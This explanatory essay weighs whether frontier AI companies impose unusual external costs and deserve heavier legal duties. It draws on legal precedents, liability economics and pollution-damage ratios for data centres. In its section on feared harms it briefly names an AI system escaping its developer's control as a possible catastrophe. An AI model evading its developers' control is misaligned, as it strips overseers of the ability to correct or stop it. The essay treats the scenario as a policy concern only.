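# The societal impact of frontier AI companies compared with other industries, and the case for heavier corporate duties

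## What is claimed about frontier AI companies?

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A model is a large piece of software that the company trains on very large amounts of text, images and other data. The company then sells access to it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or through a connection that other firms build into their own products. The same model can draft a contract, write and test software, summarise a patient's notes or answer a pupil's question. Newer models also work as agents, which means they carry out a series of steps on a computer, with little supervision, to reach a goal set by the user.

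Some people argue that frontier AI companies expose the rest of society to more harm and risk than ordinary firms do, and should therefore have heavier legal duties. This argument has several parts, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### Few developers, many users

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count "five to ten firms" at the frontier in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are the developers with the most computing power. The leading Chinese laboratories compete with them on capability, but China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according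 to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

The frontier companies' technical lead is short. In October 2026, Epoch AI compared models' cyber skills and found that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including businesses (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). It had passed one billion users by July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and they can include a person twice if that person has two accounts or two devices. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*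 cites OpenAI's own research for this problem. OpenAI also reported more than nine million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, has made a broader estimate covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It found that 18.8% of the world's working-age people, roughly a billion, used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% across the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives much higher numbers, with 88% of organisations using AI and generative AI reaching nearly 53% of the population within three years. The two population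 figures can both be right only if they count different populations or different kinds of use. On Microsoft's count, about four in five working-age people do not use AI, so they would bear any harm from it without benefiting directly.

One model can affect many sectors at once because many products share it. A faulty brake pad harms people in cars, but a hospital, a bank, a school and a recruitment agency may each buy software from a different supplier without knowing that all four products run on the same model. If that model tends to mark down certain applicants, or if outsiders can trick it into revealing private data, the fault appears in every product that relies on it. A model that helps a security engineer find a hole in a program can also help a thief find it. Benefits and repairs spread the same way. A company that runs its own model can correct it for every customer in a day, but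 nobody can do that for copies that people have already downloaded.

### External costs and price effects

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not involved in it and is not reflected in its price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920 without using the word. Factory smoke was one of his examples. Suppose a factory saves $60 a day by running without a filter, and the laundry next door spends $150 a day washing soot out of its sheets. The factory's prices cover coal and wages but not soot, and nobody gains the $150 that the laundry loses. If a court or a tax makes the factory pay for the soot, the factory will buy the filter, and the two businesses together will be $90 a day better off. Economists call this internalising the cost, because the company that causes the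 cost also bears it and so takes it into account.

Externalities can be positive. A person who gets a flu vaccine protects unvaccinated colleagues, and a laboratory that publishes a new method helps rivals who paid nothing for it. The hour that ChatGPT saves a subscriber is not an external benefit, because the subscriber is a party to the deal. A fair account of how frontier AI companies affect outsiders has to include the benefits they receive.

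Outsiders can also lose money without any externality like smoke, as is now happening with memory chips. Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that, by the market research firm IDC's estimate, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity. IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It also expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Such forecasts change, and in August *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a steeper fall in this year's shipments than the 14% IDC now expects. But shipments already fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), which attributes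 the drop to memory costs.

So people who have never used a chatbot are paying more for phones because of AI. Most economists would still call this a price effect, or "pecuniary" externality, and would not treat it like pollution such as soot. Suppose a phone maker buys 100 chips at $10 each. AI companies bid the price up to $15, and the phone maker cuts its order to 60. It pays $300 more for those 60 chips, but the chip maker receives that $300, so the money is transferred rather than wasted. The phone maker gave up the other 40 chips because they were worth less than $15 each to it, and the AI companies bought them because they were worth at least that much to them. The phone maker and its customers are worse off, but their losses do not exceed the gains to everyone else. The high price also gives chip makers a reason to add capacity, which is how shortages usually end, although IDC expects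 no relief before the second half of 2028.

This reasoning assumes competitive markets, but a handful of firms make most of the world's memory. It also counts a dollar lost by the buyer of a $150 phone the same as a dollar gained by a chip maker's shareholder. Anyone who cares about distribution has good reason to object, but the natural remedies are competition policy or help for poorer buyers, not a charge for damage, which fits badly when the damage is somebody else's income.

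Electricity bills are harder to classify. Faivre and Cen count rising power and water prices near data centres as externalities, partly because utilities can spread the cost of new capacity over all their customers, so a household's bill can rise even if it uses no more power. In Ohio, one utility told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data centres. If a household pays for a power line that only a data centre needs, the data centre's costs have been shifted onto it. If it pays more because power has become scarce, that is closer to an ordinary price rise caused by higher demand. A single bill can contain both. Ohio's regulators addressed the shifted costs by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Faivre and Cen are stricter about what counts as an externality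 when it comes to jobs. They say that replacing workers with AI is not in itself an externality, though lost payroll taxes and extra welfare spending may be.

### Systemic risk and special duties

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure or harm spreads through connected institutions and damages a whole system. In a power grid, for example, when one overloaded line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then trip as well, and a region loses power.

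The phrase "systemic risk" has a separate legal meaning in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that it concerns general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach, and the Act presumes a market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A model can meet the legal test even if no chain of institutional failures is expected.

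Special duties are legal obligations that apply to one class of companies, in addition to those that apply to every company. A restaurant, for example, must let hygiene inspectors into its kitchen as well as obey the general law against cheating customers. A frontier AI company might have to write a safety plan, undergo tests by outsiders or report serious incidents. The EU AI Act and California's legislation on frontier models already impose some duties of this kind, so the open question is whether they should be heavier.

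### The argument in four premises

The case for heavier duties rests on four claims.

1. Frontier AI companies impose large uncompensated costs or risks on outsiders.
2. These effects exceed those of ordinary firms in size, or differ from them in kind.
3. General law, meaning the law that applies to every company, does not make the companies bear these costs.
4. Duties aimed at these companies would help more than they cost.

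Premise 1 concerns harms like soot pollution, not losses from price changes, so a long list of people who have lost money to AI does not establish it. Large total effects are easy to show but do little to support Premise 2, because a company with a billion users will have a large total of almost anything, good or bad. A comparison with other industries has to allow for the value each one produces or point to a kind of harm that the others do not cause.

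Premise 3 concerns both statutes and evidence. American negligence law already applies to companies that take too little care, even when their whole industry is equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was found at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake. They argue that, by the same reasoning, voluntary AI safety standards can already carry legal weight. But they complain that AI companies disclose so little about their testing that an injured person would struggle to show what reasonable care required. If they are right, a duty to document and disclose would make general law work better, and a new liability regime might be unnecessary.

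### Harm done, harm under way and harm feared

People on both sides often run together harms with very different evidence behind them. Some have already happened. AI companies trained models on the work of writers and artists who neither agreed nor received payment. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* a court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, so a cost to outsiders can be real and lawful at once. (How much income those authors have lost is a separate question, and much less settled.)

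Other harms are already happening but are hard to measure. Households are paying for grid upgrades, and readers and institutions spend time checking false material that costs almost nothing to produce. Cyberattacks joined this group recently. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan listed help with large-scale cyberattacks among the challenges that frontier systems "may soon" pose. A year later, Faivre and Cen wrote that recent frontier models had already lowered the effort, cost and skill an attacker needs. The change weakens the objection that worries about frontier models are only speculation, at least for cyberattacks, but it does not show how much damage attackers have done with the models.

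The largest harms people fear have not happened, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or a model helping someone build a biological weapon. If a company's work carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $500 billion, the public would bear an expected cost of $500 million a year, even though in most years nothing would happen. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones; Faivre and Cen call the probabilities "inherently speculative". They add that the possibility of catastrophe already harms society through fear and precaution. That is a weaker ground for special duties, since fear can exceed the actual danger, and they point out that developers often gain from describing their models as powerful.

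The type of harm also affects the choice of remedy. A court can calculate a past loss and order payment, but it can do little after a catastrophe, so a duty meant to prevent one has to apply while the evidence is still limited.

### Who accepts which premise

Supporters of heavier duties accept all four premises. Kierans and colleagues are among them, with their qualification about negligence law. They hold that the capabilities of general-purpose models create risk regardless of the use the developer intended, and that this calls for a wider duty of care.

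Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion but are less confident about the harm. They think frontier AI poses new kinds of risk, but say the size and timing of those risks, and the right response to them, are all uncertain. They think the main task of regulation for now is to give the public and the government better information, and they would place the duties on large developers as companies.

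Those who prefer taxes, such as Faivre and Cen, accept that the companies cause harm that others bear. They would tax some harmful activities and spend the revenue on oversight and on the people affected. They regard taxes as an addition to other rules, and as a poor tool for harms to rights such as privacy.

Defenders of general law usually grant that AI causes harm but deny premise 3. They argue that fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal used a chatbot, and that courts can apply negligence and product law to new technology as they have before. Others would regulate particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden developers just as heavily, because they raise customers' costs and so discourage adoption.

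People who see AI as an important but ordinary technology deny premise 2. They point out that electricity and computers also spread into every sector, and that societies adapted with rules for particular dangers. The comparison is strongest for harms that arrive gradually and weakest for a single release that gives many people a dangerous skill at once.

The last camp may accept the first three premises but reject the fourth. Its members expect special duties to slow useful products, push development abroad and protect the large companies that can best afford lawyers. Rules that cover only five to ten firms would spare most start-ups, but they would also miss any developer outside that group whose open-weight model reaches the same capability six months later.

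## Why do some conventional industries already carry heavier duties?

Judges and legislators put special duties on particular trades centuries before economists had a theory of externalities. A ferryman with one boat had duties that a rich wool merchant did not, because travellers at the river had nobody else to take them across. The size of a business was seldom the reason for such duties. Anyone who wants heavier duties for AI companies has to show that one of the old reasons applies to them or give a new one.

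| Business | Trigger | Main duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers and innkeepers (English common law) | Offering the service to the public at large | Serve all comers at a reasonable price; pay for lost goods even without carelessness | Travellers had few alternatives and could not watch their goods |
| Grain elevators (Illinois, 1871) | Storing different owners' grain mixed together, in a city of at least 100,000 people | Licence, $10,000 bond, price cap | Nine firms controlled the route and agreed their prices |
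| Abnormally dangerous activities (US common law) | A court's weighing of six factors | Pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution | Care cannot remove the danger |
| Nuclear power (US, 1957) | A reactor licence, with pooled cover from 100 megawatts | Buy the most insurance available and share the cost of other operators' accidents, up to a cap | Damage could exceed one operator's means, and investors wanted a limit |
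| New medicines (US, 1938 and 1962) | Wanting to sell a new drug | Show that it is safe and effective before sale | Patients and doctors cannot judge a drug by looking at it |
| Large online platforms (EU, 2022) | An average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly risk assessment, action on the risks, outside audit | A fault can reach much of the population at once |

### Carriers, innkeepers and grain elevators

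The common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, generally let a shopkeeper turn customers away and charge whatever they would pay. But an innkeeper with a vacant room had to take in any traveller who could pay. A common carrier, meaning anyone who offered to carry goods or passengers for the public, had to accept what people brought and charge a reasonable price.

Carriers and innkeepers also had to pay for most goods that went missing in their care, even if they had not been careless. Judges stopped requiring owners to prove fault because a carrier could arrange with thieves to have a load stolen, and the owner, miles away, would never be able to prove it. Chief Justice Holt gave this reason in the English case *Coggs v. Bernard* in 1703.

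The leading American case on such duties concerned grain. In the 1870s most of the harvest of seven or eight western states passed through Chicago, where warehouses called elevators moved it from railway cars into ships. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and set storage prices together every January. In 1871 Illinois required the operators to take out a licence, post a bond and charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. One of the firms, Munn & Scott, refused to take out a licence, and a court fined it $100.

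In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Waite cited Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that some private property is "affected with a public interest". Hale's examples included public ferries, whose owners had to run at proper times, keep the boat in good order and charge a reasonable toll. Waite reasoned that the elevator owners were in the same position, because they took a toll on nearly every bushel that went east and together held what might be a "virtual" monopoly. He added that the business's newness and rapid growth made no difference.

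Chicago had a problem with trust as well as prices. The warehouse operators mixed different farmers' grain together and gave each owner a receipt, which traders treated much like a banknote. A receipt was worth something only if the grain was in the bin, and the public's trust in the operators proved "quite unjustified", according to American Heritage. The Illinois constitution of 1870 had already required the operators to publish sworn weekly statements of their stocks and to let receipt holders inspect the grain and the books.

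Justice Field dissented. He objected that the public has an interest in almost every business, including clothing, books and housing, so the majority's principle would let a legislature fix any price it liked. He thought a state could fairly control prices only where it had given the owner some special privilege. But he accepted that a state could impose safety rules, such as setting the thickness of a building's walls, requiring exits in a theatre and forbidding the storage of nitroglycerine near neighbours.

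In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court followed *Munn* and upheld a New York cap of five-eighths of a cent a bushel. For some years afterward, it struck down price controls on businesses that it thought were not "affected with a public interest." In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, the Court abandoned the idea that such businesses form a closed class. An American legislature therefore no longer has to prove that AI companies belong to that class before regulating them. *Munn* still helps explain why access to a bottleneck may justify special rules. An AI company that cut off customers with nowhere else to go would raise a similar problem. But a case for duties to prevent a model from helping a thief break into a bank has to draw on the law of dangerous activities, because that harm isn't a problem of access.

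### Dangerous activities

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, unlike the negligence rule that governs most American accidents. It applies to a short list of activities such as blasting. The usual guide to that list is section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that many courts follow although no legislature enacted it. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reproduces its six factors:

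- the degree of risk to people or property;
- the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The economist and lawyer Steven Shavell explains the economic logic of the third factor in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Suppose a quarry earns $500 from each blast after the cost of every sensible precaution, and each blast has a 1% chance of doing $80,000 of damage to nearby houses. The expected damage is $800, so each blast leaves society $300 worse off on average. Under a negligence rule, the quarry pays nothing because it was careful, so it keeps blasting. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $800 per blast on average, so it stops or finds another way to break rock. Both rules can produce the right amount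 of care, but only strict liability also gives the company a reason to do less of the activity. A federal court in Virginia stated the same principle in *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991), quoting an earlier ruling that the company may carry on the activity but "must pay its way".

Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and the use of a toxic substance is not enough to qualify. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that the manufacturer that shipped the chemical was not strictly liable, largely because careful maintenance of the car could have prevented the leak. Illinois Courts guidance cites that case alongside another in which judges refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic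 industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply these factors to AI. They think that developing and releasing frontier systems "could conceivably qualify", since few firms do it and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. They also note that courts are cautious, and that judges usually decline to impose this kind of liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That would matter most for models that anyone can download.

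The result could also depend on which version of the *Restatement* a court follows. Under the second, a company could argue that the value of its models to a billion users outweighs their dangers. The third replaced the six factors with a two-part test, as *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) explains, and value to the community is no longer a direct factor. The new test asks whether the activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Building a frontier model is certainly uncommon. Using one is not, so a good deal would turn on which of the two a court took to be the activity. (Several legislators have proposed settling the matter by statute, with strict liability bills written for AI.)

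### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear power station had opened. A government study that March estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. Insurers were willing to cover $60 million per reactor. Congress added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the $560 million total, about a twelfth of the property damage in the study's worst case.

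The operators have since taken over most of the government's share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry the maximum commercial insurance available, now $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors, including those not involved, pay up to $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments come to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a possible 5% surcharge on the owners' payments. After a severe radioactive release, the operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

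Pooling reduces the problem of a company that cannot pay for the harm it does, and gives every operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. The arrangement has had only a mild test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs and began advancing living expenses to evacuated families almost at once, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

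Critics call the cap on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy, and the figures for a large accident support them. Media reports put the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radioactivity, at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion, so Congress or the victims would have to cover the other $42 billion or more. Supporters reply that a guaranteed $16 billion per reactor, paid quickly, is worth more to victims than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility.

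In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress gave the nuclear industry insurance duties that no ordinary industry has. The same act relieved the industry of part of the cost of its worst accidents, because Congress wanted private investors to build reactors. This makes the act an awkward precedent for people who simply want AI companies to pay more. Nuclear safety depends mainly on a separate system of licences and inspections.

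### Medicines and large online platforms

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

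In 1938, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object in time, the drug could go on sale. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Manufacturers then had to prove that a drug worked and was safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

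Drug companies' duties depend on the product, so a start-up with one drug faces the same basic test as a multinational. Patients cannot tell whether a drug is safe and effective by trying it, because a recovery may be luck and a side effect may take years to appear. The manufacturer could find out through trials but may prefer not to know. Requiring approval before sale makes the company produce the evidence and lets a public body check it, though the checking also delays patients' access to good drugs.

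The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, assigns its heaviest duties largely by size. They apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners must assess each year how the service may spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must act on the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

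Very large online platforms carry heavier duties because of their reach. A change in how a small forum ranks its posts affects a few thousand people, while the same change on a very large platform can alter what a whole country reads the next morning. But the number of users is only a rough measure of danger. The online fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform, arguing that a clothes shop posed no such risk, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in 2025. The number also matters only for businesses that spread other people's content, so a supermarket chain with 50 million customers has none of these duties.

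### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

These regimes developed separately, and politics shaped all of them. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) gives a general account, based on four conditions, of when a government should set safety rules in advance and when it should leave people to sue afterwards.

The choice between liability and regulation depends first on who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own operations better than an official does. This favours liability, because the threat of a lawsuit leaves the company free to choose the cheapest effective precaution. The case for regulation is stronger where a public body can learn things that a single firm would not, for example by funding research on a slow-acting poison.

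Heavier duties also make sense when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a chemical store with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $100 million of damage. A sprinkler system costing $400,000 a year would remove the risk, and is well worth buying because the expected damage is $1 million a year. But the owner can lose only $10 million, so the expected liability is $100,000 a year, and a purely self-interested owner will not buy the sprinklers. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and a rule requiring sprinklers solves the problem.

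A company may also never be sued. Victims may not know what hurt them, may each have lost too little to hire a lawyer, or may fall ill after the company has closed. In theory a court can correct for this by raising the damages. If victims succeed only one time in four, it can order four times the harm, so that the company again expects to pay the full cost. But the company is then more likely to be unable to pay, since one that could find $100 million may not be able to find $400 million.

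The last condition is the cost of running each system. Regulators need inspectors every year, even when nothing goes wrong, while courts are needed only after an accident. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

Differences in knowledge and the cost of running each system thus tend to favour liability, while the risk that those who cause harm cannot pay for it or may not be sued favours regulation. Shavell thought that practice fitted this pattern fairly well, since governments regulate health and environmental hazards heavily and leave everyday accidents mainly to the courts. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally best, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. American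 drug law works roughly this way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that regulation can increase useful activity, provided that the regulator knows enough to write a sensible standard. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm may still lose a case, and the fear of that discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. A clear standard set in advance can reduce this fear. They argue that meeting the standard should free a company from liability entirely in some situations and only reduce what it pays in others.

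### How special rules can protect established firms

Critics usually object that special duties end up serving established companies, which know the officials and gain whenever a rule keeps a rival out.

From 1938 a federal agency, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, treated American airlines as common carriers and decided which of them could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A new airline had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could dispute this. Stephen Breyer reported in *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) that 79 companies applied to enter the scheduled domestic business between 1950 and 1974, and that the board accepted none of them. Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines for trips of similar length.

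Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes and fares in stages after 1978, but it kept the separate system for certifying aircraft, pilots and maintenance. The airline evidence is therefore strong against rules that let officials or competitors decide whether the market needs another firm, but much less relevant to safety tests that any competent newcomer can pass.

Safety rules can still favour large firms, since a $5 million testing programme is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but would put a start-up out of business. A size threshold like the EU's spares small firms most of that cost, although it may discourage them from growing past it. An AI licence that depended on whether existing developers thought another developer was needed would repeat the mistake made with airlines. Requiring the largest developers to test their models would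 carry much less risk of keeping out new competitors.

### Six tests for AI companies

Size alone has rarely been enough to justify heavier duties. Illinois used a city's population to decide which grain elevators to regulate, and the EU counts users only for online platforms and search engines. When financial regulators score the largest banks for special treatment, they also consider how closely a bank is tied to others and how hard it would be to replace. The cases suggest six better tests. No regime depended on all six, and an industry that met only one might need only one kind of duty.

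- Severity: could the activity kill many people or destroy property on a large scale even when the company is careful? Congress did not wait for a nuclear accident, so a record of deaths is not essential. It did have an engineering study of how an accident could happen and what it could cost. Supporters of heavier duties for AI would need something comparable, with a route from model to disaster that outside experts could check and evidence that reasonable safeguards would not block it.
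- Spread: how far would one failure travel, and would it reach people who never chose the product? A count of users does not answer this. Someone would have to show that a single fault in a model really does cause harm in many hospitals, banks or schools at about the same time, before the developer or its customers could correct it.
- Control by few: Chicago's nine elevator firms agreed their prices and stood across the only practical route. There may be as few frontier developers, but they compete hard, and free models follow some months behind. The case for AI needs evidence that a small group can set the terms on which others get the most capable models, and can keep that position for long enough to matter.
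- Inability to pay: the comparison is between the worst plausible damages and a company's assets plus its insurance. A large developer could probably survive a judgment of $500 million. A loss on the scale of Fukushima is another matter, and as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it is worth.
- Hidden information: supporters would have to show that developers know important things about their models' dangers that customers, victims and officials cannot find out, or could discover them and choose not to. Proof of this would support duties to test and disclose. It would be a weaker argument for detailed technical rules, because officials who know less than the companies are likely to write bad ones. A related difficulty is tracing harm to its source. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example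 of a person whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system, and who may never learn that AI was involved.
- Lack of alternatives: a traveller at the river could not wait for a second ferry. For AI the relevant evidence is how long a hospital or a bank would take to move to another model, what would stop working in the meantime, and whether the replacement would depend on the same cloud provider. If most customers could switch within a day, this test would fail, however many of them there were.

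## How do AI companies' economic and environmental costs compare with those of other industries?

The claim that AI companies harm outsiders more than ordinary firms do is easiest to check for pollution, because economists already measure pollution on a common scale. They have no such scale for lost jobs or for a new technology's benefits to people who didn't pay for it, so those comparisons are rougher.

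### Pollution damage per dollar of value added

In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated what each American industry's air pollution cost other people in 2002. In a computer model of how pollution travels and whom it reaches, they added one ton of a pollutant at one source, such as a particular power station, and recalculated the damage across the country. Most of the damage was early deaths, which they valued using a starting figure of $6 million for an average worker. The rest included illness, lost crops and corroded buildings.

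They repeated this for about 10,000 sources and six pollutants. A source's gross external damages are the damage from one more ton multiplied by the number of tons emitted, and an industry's total is the sum across its sources. "Gross" means the figure does not subtract what polluters already pay for permits or in pollution taxes.

Big industries usually do more damage than small ones, so Muller and his co-authors divided each industry's total damage by its value added, which is the value of what it sells minus the value of what it buys from other firms. For example, a bakery that sells $500,000 of bread and spends $300,000 on flour and power has a value added of $200,000. If smoke from its ovens does $20,000 of damage to the neighbours, its ratio is 10%.

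Coal-fired power stations caused $53.4 billion of damage in 2002, or 2.2 times their value added. The ratio ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 under other assumptions, mainly about how deadly fine particles are and the dollar value assigned to a death. Waste incinerators had a ratio of 6.7, livestock farming 0.56 and trucking 0.10.

A ratio above one does not mean the country would be better off without the industry. If coal plants had paid for their damage, they would have charged more for electricity and cleaned up much of their smoke. Muller and colleagues calculated that an efficient cap on sulphur dioxide would have removed about $30 billion of the harm. Sewage works had a ratio of 4.7, but few people would want to close them. Their value added is too low because their fees are less than clean rivers are worth. Value added also understates the benefit of AI companies that give away a popular product.

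A related measure compares a company's climate damage with its profit. In *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025) multiplied the greenhouse gas emissions of each of about 15,000 listed companies by $190 a ton, an estimate of the worldwide harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A company that emitted a million tons and made an operating profit of $1 billion would have damages equal to 19% of its profit. The average was 44%, raised by a few very heavy emitters, and the median was 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim (2023). For power companies that burn fossil fuels, The Hill reported damages of about seven times annual profit.

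This measure understates the pollution AI companies cause because it counts only the gases a company emits directly. A company that buys all its electricity scores close to zero, no matter how many data centres it uses. The measure also isn't useful for companies that run at a loss, which may include young companies spending heavily on computers.

Deaths are a cruder measure, but easier to grasp. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Smokers choose to buy tobacco, although addiction complicates that choice, so the external harm is strictly the deaths of at least 1.6 million non-smokers from other people's smoke. The Health Effects Institute (2025) estimates that air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, including 4.9 million from outdoor fine particles and 2.8 million from household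 smoke. Power stations, vehicles, farms and kitchen stoves all contributed, so the total can't be attributed to any single industry.

### The same ratio for data centres

In the 2002 accounts, the ratio for the information sector, which includes data processing, rounded to zero. This was largely because the accounts attributed the air pollution from generating electricity to power stations rather than to their customers. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) attributes it to the customers instead.

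About 2,800 American data centres used roughly 251 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, between 5% and 6% of what the country produced. Generating each megawatt-hour did about $98 of damage on average, or $24.6 billion in total. That is about 4.5% of the data processing and hosting industry's value added, which was $544 billion in 2024, the latest year available.

Climate damage makes up $20 billion of the total. The 2002 ratios exclude it, so a fair comparison with coal uses only the remaining $4.6 billion from local air pollution. This lowers the ratio to 0.8%.

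| US activity | Damage counted | Damage ($ billion a year) | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power, 2002 | Local air pollution | 53.4 | 220% |
| Livestock farming, 2002 | Local air pollution | 14.8 | 56% |
| Oil refineries, 2002 | Local air pollution | 4.9 | 18% |
| Trucking, 2002 | Local air pollution | 9.2 | 10% |
| Data centres, 2025 | Local air pollution from power stations | 4.6 | 0.8% |
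| Data centres, 2025 | The same, plus climate damage | 24.6 | 4.5% |

The 2002 figures are in 2000 dollars and the newer ones are in 2025 dollars, so inflation makes data centres' damage look larger by comparison. The United States also has fewer and cleaner coal plants than it did in 2002. The rows can't be added together, because some of the pollution in the data-centre rows comes from coal.

AI causes only part of the damage from data centres. Muller put its share at $3.7 billion, using an International Energy Agency estimate that AI consumes about 15% of data centres' electricity. Cryptocurrency mining caused about a quarter of the total damage, or roughly $6 billion. AI's share has probably risen since then, but even the full $24.6 billion also covers streaming, banking and every other online service, and the AI portion includes thousands of companies that run models without developing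 any.

Muller's ratio omits pollution from chip manufacturing and on-site generators at data centres, as well as harm from noise and water use. It also assumes that each data centre draws on the average mix of power stations in its region. It therefore understates the damage when new demand keeps an old coal plant open, as is already happening in some regions, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

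Ratios of damage to value added are much less reliable for single states. North Dakota's data centres caused damage worth 5.5 times the state's value added from data hosting, while California earned 37% of the industry's national value added and its data centres caused 2% of the damage. Much of this difference probably reflects where companies keep their offices and engineers, since a server farm in North Dakota may earn money for a firm in San Francisco.

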